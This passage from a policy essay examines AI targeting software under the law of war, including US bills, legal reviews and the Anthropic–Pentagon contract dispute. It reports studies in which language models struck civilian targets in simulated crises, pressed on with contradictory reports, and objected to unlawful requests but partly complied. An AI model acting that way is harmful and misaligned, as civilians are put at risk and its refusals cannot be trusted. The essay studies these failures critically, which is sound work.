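With so little evidence, the software makes no recommendation, and Yusuf stays protected. The army would have to forbid officers to treat the lack of a recommendation as a score of 50%, or to substitute their own guess.

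Each piece of evidence has an expiry date. A claim about who is carrying a phone might be valid for an hour, a photograph of a building for a month, and evidence of a lasting role for half a year. Evidence of direct participation expires when the hostile act ends. When evidence expires, the answer that depended on it goes back to "not shown" until someone checks again.

The file also records which definition of the armed wing the analyst used, where each item came from, what counted against it, and who overrode a warning. If a commander decides that photographs remain valid for five years instead of a month, the file records his name next to the change.

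This design would catch the error about Yusuf. It would also catch the errors about the teacher on the payroll, because a salary doesn't show a combat role, and about the driver of the tractor on 7 October, if the only evidence was a video from 2023. The entry for the school in Minab would have expired long before 2026. The design would not detect that Yusuf's son had borrowed the phone ten minutes earlier, or that a fighter had left the group last week. It would approve every cook in the armed wing as a target if officials had defined members to include cooks, and the officer would still have to judge whether bombing a family's flat was proportionate.

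False evidence is the greatest danger. Suppose that in the invented region, with 30,000 members of the group and 1,070,000 civilians, the army can find good evidence on each of the four questions about membership for 70% of members, but also finds misleading evidence on each for 10% of civilians. If the answers are independent, all four are satisfied for 0.7⁴ of the members, or about 7,200 people, and for 0.1⁴ of the civilians, or 107. More than 98% of the people on the list are then members. But if one civilian in 1,000 has a personal enemy who tells the army that he commands a mortar team, that one lie provides false evidence on all four questions. Such lies add about 1,070 civilians to the list and reduce the share of members to about 86%. To reduce this danger, the army should mark in the file every answer that depends on the same source and require a second source.

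Even the good version misses about three-quarters of the members, some of whom will go on to kill people. A commander would be right to raise this as a real drawback. The army could still watch those members, arrest them where it controls the ground, or gather better evidence. It could also attack anyone it found fighting.

### What language models do when asked

Arkin's governor needed programmers to write out each rule. Language models have already been trained on the Geneva Conventions and a great deal of commentary on them, so an army might hope to use one as a legal check. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested how these models behave.

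Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests that openly broke rules of customary law, such as asking how to disguise fighters as civilians, and sent each one to eight models as a single message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request, GPT-4o refused 98.8%, and Mistral Large had the lowest rate at 88.8%. Many refusals gave no reason. After the researchers added a standing instruction about the law, the share of requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with an explanation rose from 25% to 98%, and the share of lawful questions it answered rose from 66% to 94%. The models did less well with requests in technical language or for computer code. Some objected to these requests and then supplied part of what the user had asked for.

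*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls these results encouraging but fragile, because the refusals may not hold up under long exchanges, manipulation or more autonomous use. A more basic limitation is that officers rarely say they are asking for help with a crime. Nobody using Lavender had to ask for help killing a civilian, because the target's file already described him as an operative.

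*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in a simulated crisis without asking them for anything unlawful. In each simulation, six countries, all run by the same model, chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. They had 30 actions to choose from. Fifteen were strikes, including five on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Over 30 simulations per model, Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

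GPT-4o, which had refused nearly all of Mavi's requests, averaged 1.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation in Drinkall's game. Each simulation allowed as many as 252 choices, so the rate was about 0.6% if the countries used them all. A model that makes so few errors looks very safe in a short test. As the crisis went on, average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models, and he accepts that the models may have been encouraged to attack because half the options on the menu were strikes.

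The main difficulty is applying the rules, not knowing them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics. The models scored between 81.1% and 95.4%, but were weaker on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees, where intent and duty matter more. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions, so a model can choose it without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

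In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply the law when planning military action. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the legal limits 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%. Compressing one of them to save memory cut its score from 31% to 7.5%. This matters to an army that wants to run a model in a vehicle with no network connection. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, and the models had usually failed to notice that a legal limit applied. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores.

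Refusals were a poor guide to legality. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but also broke the rules more often. All three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario with similar violence set in the former Soviet Union.

The models were also bad at abstaining. The quality score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. Contradictory reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when 40% of the information was contradicted. The models didn't reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification, and tended to pick one report and continue. An army that wants a model to abstain would therefore do better to enforce this outside the model, as in Yusuf's redesigned file, where a missing answer automatically blocks a recommendation.

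A smaller experiment supports splitting the legal judgement into parts. Li and colleagues had five models judge plans from 27 scenarios. The models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time when they followed checklists written by experts in military law, and 71.1% of the time without them. With the checklists, they also wrongly judged fewer lawful plans to be unlawful. The gap in agreement is only about five scenarios per model, so the exact figures could easily change. In the main test, three of the nine models being tested also scored the answers using such checklists, so its results depend on this method.

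If the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes a general pattern, a good test score may not carry over to a real operation.

### Refusal as a fault

Builders of military models tend to treat a refusal as a malfunction. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, reasonably, since their questions ask for the lawful course. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, argue for closed military models that never refuse. They have a point, because a soldier who asks how an enemy mine works may need the answer quickly. But if the model never refuses, the army would have to enforce limits outside the model.

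The companies' own limits would not have protected Yusuf, because an officer who approves a strike on him after 20 seconds doesn't cross a red line about autonomous weapons. In February 2026 a contract dispute began between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over the company's limits on military use. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not reject defence work and presented its guardrails as a way to keep fully autonomous weapons within safe and reliable technical limits. Shoker and Dorsey think companies' red lines set a very low bar because they concentrate on such extreme cases.

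Outsiders also can't tell how well built-in safeguards work. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), on companies' responsibility under international criminal law, argues that claims of "safety by design" are hard to assess unless people know how developers trained a system and whether anyone can override it. This is also true of an army's own software. Yusuf's redesigned file would record every override, but the army would keep the record, and his family would probably never see it.

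## Testing, legal review and rules for use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before an army starts using its software, and so before there are any overrides to record. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law binding on that state. Each state does its own reviews and need not publish them. Article 36 does not bind the United States or Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty. The Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own directives.

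### Whether advice needs a review

On a narrow reading of Article 36, the program that scored Yusuf needs no legal review because it does not itself injure anyone. If helping someone choose a target made software a weapon, binoculars, maps and spreadsheets would seem to be weapons too, and armies do not put those through legal review.

The wider reading is more convincing. It relies on the words "means or method", which the drafters added to "weapon". Bombing people at home at night because a program ranks them above 0.8 is a method of fighting, however the program itself is classified. This reading doesn't have to require reviews of binoculars, because a soldier must interpret what he sees through them, whereas the program supplies the interpretation that a man is a member of an armed group. A state could reasonably limit its reviews to software that identifies whom or what to attack.

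Even then, the test in Article 36 suits a poison gas better than a ranking program. The army could lawfully use Yusuf's score to decide whether to watch him, so a reviewer could hardly reject the program outright. He would have to approve it on conditions, such as a definition of "member", a minimum threshold and a check on who is carrying the phone. A commander who later set the threshold below that minimum would be using the program in a way the reviewer had not approved. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews says states should repeat them after modifying a weapon, but a person who changes a setting may not realize that this could count as a modification.

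A reviewer also needs to know how the program behaves. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, which leaves legal reviews without adequate information. Engineers can't verify a machine-learning system by formal proof, as they can some other software, so they rely on simulations and trials, which show only part of how it behaves. Data from one war may also be a poor test of how the system will behave in the next.

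### What a test should cover

In the best-known figures on its accuracy, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg published these figures in early 2024, and Just Security gives no date for the tests. The Pentagon does not appear to have released a newer comparison, so the public can't tell how well the version used in Iran recognises tanks or schools.

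The two percentages also don't show how well analysts and software would do together, which depends on how the analysts use the software. Suppose their mistakes are independent. If analysts look only at what Maven has flagged, they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50%, of the tanks. If they search all the images themselves and use Maven to catch what they missed, they miss only 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6%, of the tanks and find about 94%.

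Marking a vehicle as a tank when either an analyst or Maven identifies it as one finds more tanks than requiring both to agree, but it also puts more people driving tractors at risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts and Maven each independently mistake 10% of tractors for tanks. Requiring both to agree would wrongly mark 1% of tractors, while accepting either identification would wrongly mark 19%.

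Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, argued in August 2026 that a model should be tested together with its data and screens, the operators, the command structure and the tempo. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when officers have thousands of outputs to review and only seconds for each. Companies' own tests rarely measure how far tired people defer to a model, or whether they lose the skill to contradict it. AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and they don't consider the law of war when deciding whether a model is safe to sell. New laws tend to follow the companies' priorities, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so leave out software that advises on targets.

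An army could run such a test before a war. It might hide 200 files on known civilians among several thousand others and have its usual reviewers check them at different speeds. If the reviewers caught 160 of the 200 with 15 minutes for each file, and 60 with three minutes, the commander would know that they missed 100 more civilians at the faster pace. Reviewers who know that nobody will die may behave differently, and planted files may be easier to spot than real mistakes. Despite these flaws, a lawyer would learn far more from the test than from a tank-recognition score.

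Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. A defender of the software could object that no army has had to prove this about its human analysts, and that delay will lead to more deaths if the software is better than they are. That is a good objection to demanding perfection, but not to running an exercise twice, with and without the software, and comparing the results.

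### Slotkin's comparison and Schiff's civilians

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in March, would require an AI system to be compared with people, but only in a narrow case. The bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch nuclear weapons, to track or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the ban on autonomous killing for up to a year at a time by certifying that circumstances were extraordinary and that the system was no more likely than trained operators to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" when doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. The bill would not require this comparison for a program that ranks Yusuf for an officer to approve.

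Congress could extend this standard to advisory software. Early Maven would have failed it, since the software missed 40% of the tanks and human analysts missed 16%. But the wording would need to change. If a commander means to strike everyone on an armed group's payroll, killing a teacher on that payroll matches his intent and doesn't count as an error. The standard would also permit more deaths if the software had the same error rate as people but found more targets. The military would first have to document how often its own people are wrong, which it has had little reason to do.

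Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) would require tests with "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". For Yusuf's army, that would mean including repairmen, aid convoys and fighters' brothers in the test data, as well as fighters and random members of the public. The bill would also allow, but not require, testers to check whether operators have enough time to judge a recommendation and can reject it, which is close to what Shoker and Dorsey want. It sets no pass mark, so testers would have no standard in the bill for deciding how many repairmen a system could mistake for fighters before it failed.

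Schiff's bill covers AI that recommends or prioritises targets, as the program that scored Yusuf did, but only if the AI is part of a weapon system. A program that only produces a list may not qualify. The bill also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets from its rules on design, legal review and prohibited uses. Its ban on inferring a person's ethnicity or religion would therefore not apply to them, even though such inference is a real danger in a targeting program trained where most fighters belong to one group.

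Senators introduced four other bills on military AI in 2026. The table draws on the texts and on Just Security's comparison of them.

| Sponsor | Main requirement | Effect on software that only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Bans on three uses, with an error-rate test for one waiver | Little, except for uses against people in the United States |
| Schiff | A named accountable commander, records of targeting decisions, tests with civilians present | Uncertain, because of the exemptions |
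| Kelly | Testing against jamming and deception, and certification before use | The certification covers only autonomous weapons |
| Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain outputs, and audits of high-consequence uses | Probably substantial, if targeting advice counts as high-consequence |
| Coons and Reed | Testing, and sorting of AI by how much human judgment it needs | Some, through the sorting |
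| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects operators' skills and performance | Information, but no limit on use |

None of them limits the pace of strikes, so an army could name an accountable commander, keep perfect records and still process 2,000 targets in four days. They also do not systematically require an assessment of how a system is likely to affect civilians before the military deploys it.

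The simplest rule for advisory software is in a House bill that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced on 17 July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would have to verify every AI-generated target with a source that isn't AI. That could have helped Yusuf if the source was a person who knew him. It would not have protected the school in Minab if the source was the military's own database, where human analysts had recorded the site as a base years before. The rule ought to require a recent, independent source, which matters more than whether the source involves AI.

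### Directive 3000.09 and the defence bill

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It was written for weapons that select and attack targets, so it mostly doesn't cover a program that prepares a target list for an officer.

The House's annual defence bill would require the policy to cover AI that advises on the use of force or materially influences decisions about it, according to a summary of part of the bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the proposal explicitly includes target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington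 think tank, told the magazine it would be a "big change". In conventional planning, he said, many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, favoured oversight but worried that the Pentagon would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

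This proposal would affect Yusuf's file more directly than any ban on autonomous weapons. Its weakness is that Congress would name the topics, including testing, human involvement and audits, but leave the Pentagon to write the rules. The Pentagon has cut most of the staff at its civilian protection center. The committee's draft also called for a framework to put new AI models into use rapidly, so the Pentagon would have to write the safeguards while speeding up adoption.

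The Senate's version is more detailed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Armed Services Committee approved it on 10 June and that it largely follows the proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that they understand the context, can stop the use of force and can ensure that it is lawful. The military would have to train people to question the software and keep a central record of its failures. Just Security notes that the text includes Slotkin's three bans without her waiver. Omitting the waiver strengthens the ban on autonomous killing but removes the only comparison with human error rates.

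Neither version was law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war. House leaders had tied the bill to a disputed law on voter identification. In mid-October the Senate text still had only the committee's approval (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits into the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Nobody has reported a final text since. Compromise versions usually pass in December or January, so the sections on targeting may still become law or be dropped in negotiations.

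### The supplier's terms

While the law remains unsettled, company contracts have become one of the few places to set written limits on military AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

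The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, subject to law, should decide what its armed forces do, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker may restrict it. Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and that the government shouldn't punish it for saying so. These positions conflict less than they appear to in the dispute, because the Pentagon could have refused Anthropic's terms and bought from someone else without calling the company a security risk.

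The courts have split over the designations, which rest on different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

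Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have helped Yusuf, and neither would its limit on surveillance, since he doesn't live in the United States. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces in the war with Iran reportedly used Maven, with Claude built into it, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard in principle forbids attacks on civilians, but it depends on the department's own view of whom it may attack.

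Limits on autonomous weapons do not cover advisory software because a single human approval is enough to take a system outside the usual definition of such a weapon, even if the officer spent 20 seconds on the approval and the software did everything else. Legislators also have a practical reason to exclude advisory software, since a ban broad enough to cover Lavender might also cover harmless uses, such as an analyst sorting satellite pictures with AI and then studying each one carefully. A rule on advisory software must therefore define how much checking makes an approval real, and few of the American proposals address this.

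### Geneva, June 2026

States met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58. Governments had already signed several declarations on the subject, including the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Human Rights Watch complained in its briefing for the meeting that these declarations use "responsibility" in the abstract, which may obscure states' existing duties. In 2025 the ICRC had asked states to keep such software in a supporting role but had not asked them to give it up.

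Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states put safeguards in place, including human control that stays within users' mental limits. That condition would address the pace of strikes, which the Senate bills do not. Human Rights Watch also called for states to disclose AI's role in their use of force.

The word "basis" could leave a loophole, because an army could say that its officers' judgment is the basis of every attack and that the software only informs that judgment, as Israel's military says of Lavender. A moratorium would be easier to apply if it named particular uses, such as putting a person on a target list because of a score. It could then allow a program that only warns of civilians near a target. The armies that rely most on these tools seem unlikely to accept either version while they believe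 their rivals would not.

Human Rights Watch also wants states to keep data out of targeting systems if they gathered it in ways that infringe human rights. Schiff's bill restricts the use of location data, but only for people in the United States. The condition in the Human Rights Watch briefing has no such limit, so the army in Yusuf's case would have to justify taking his phone records before it computed a score from them.
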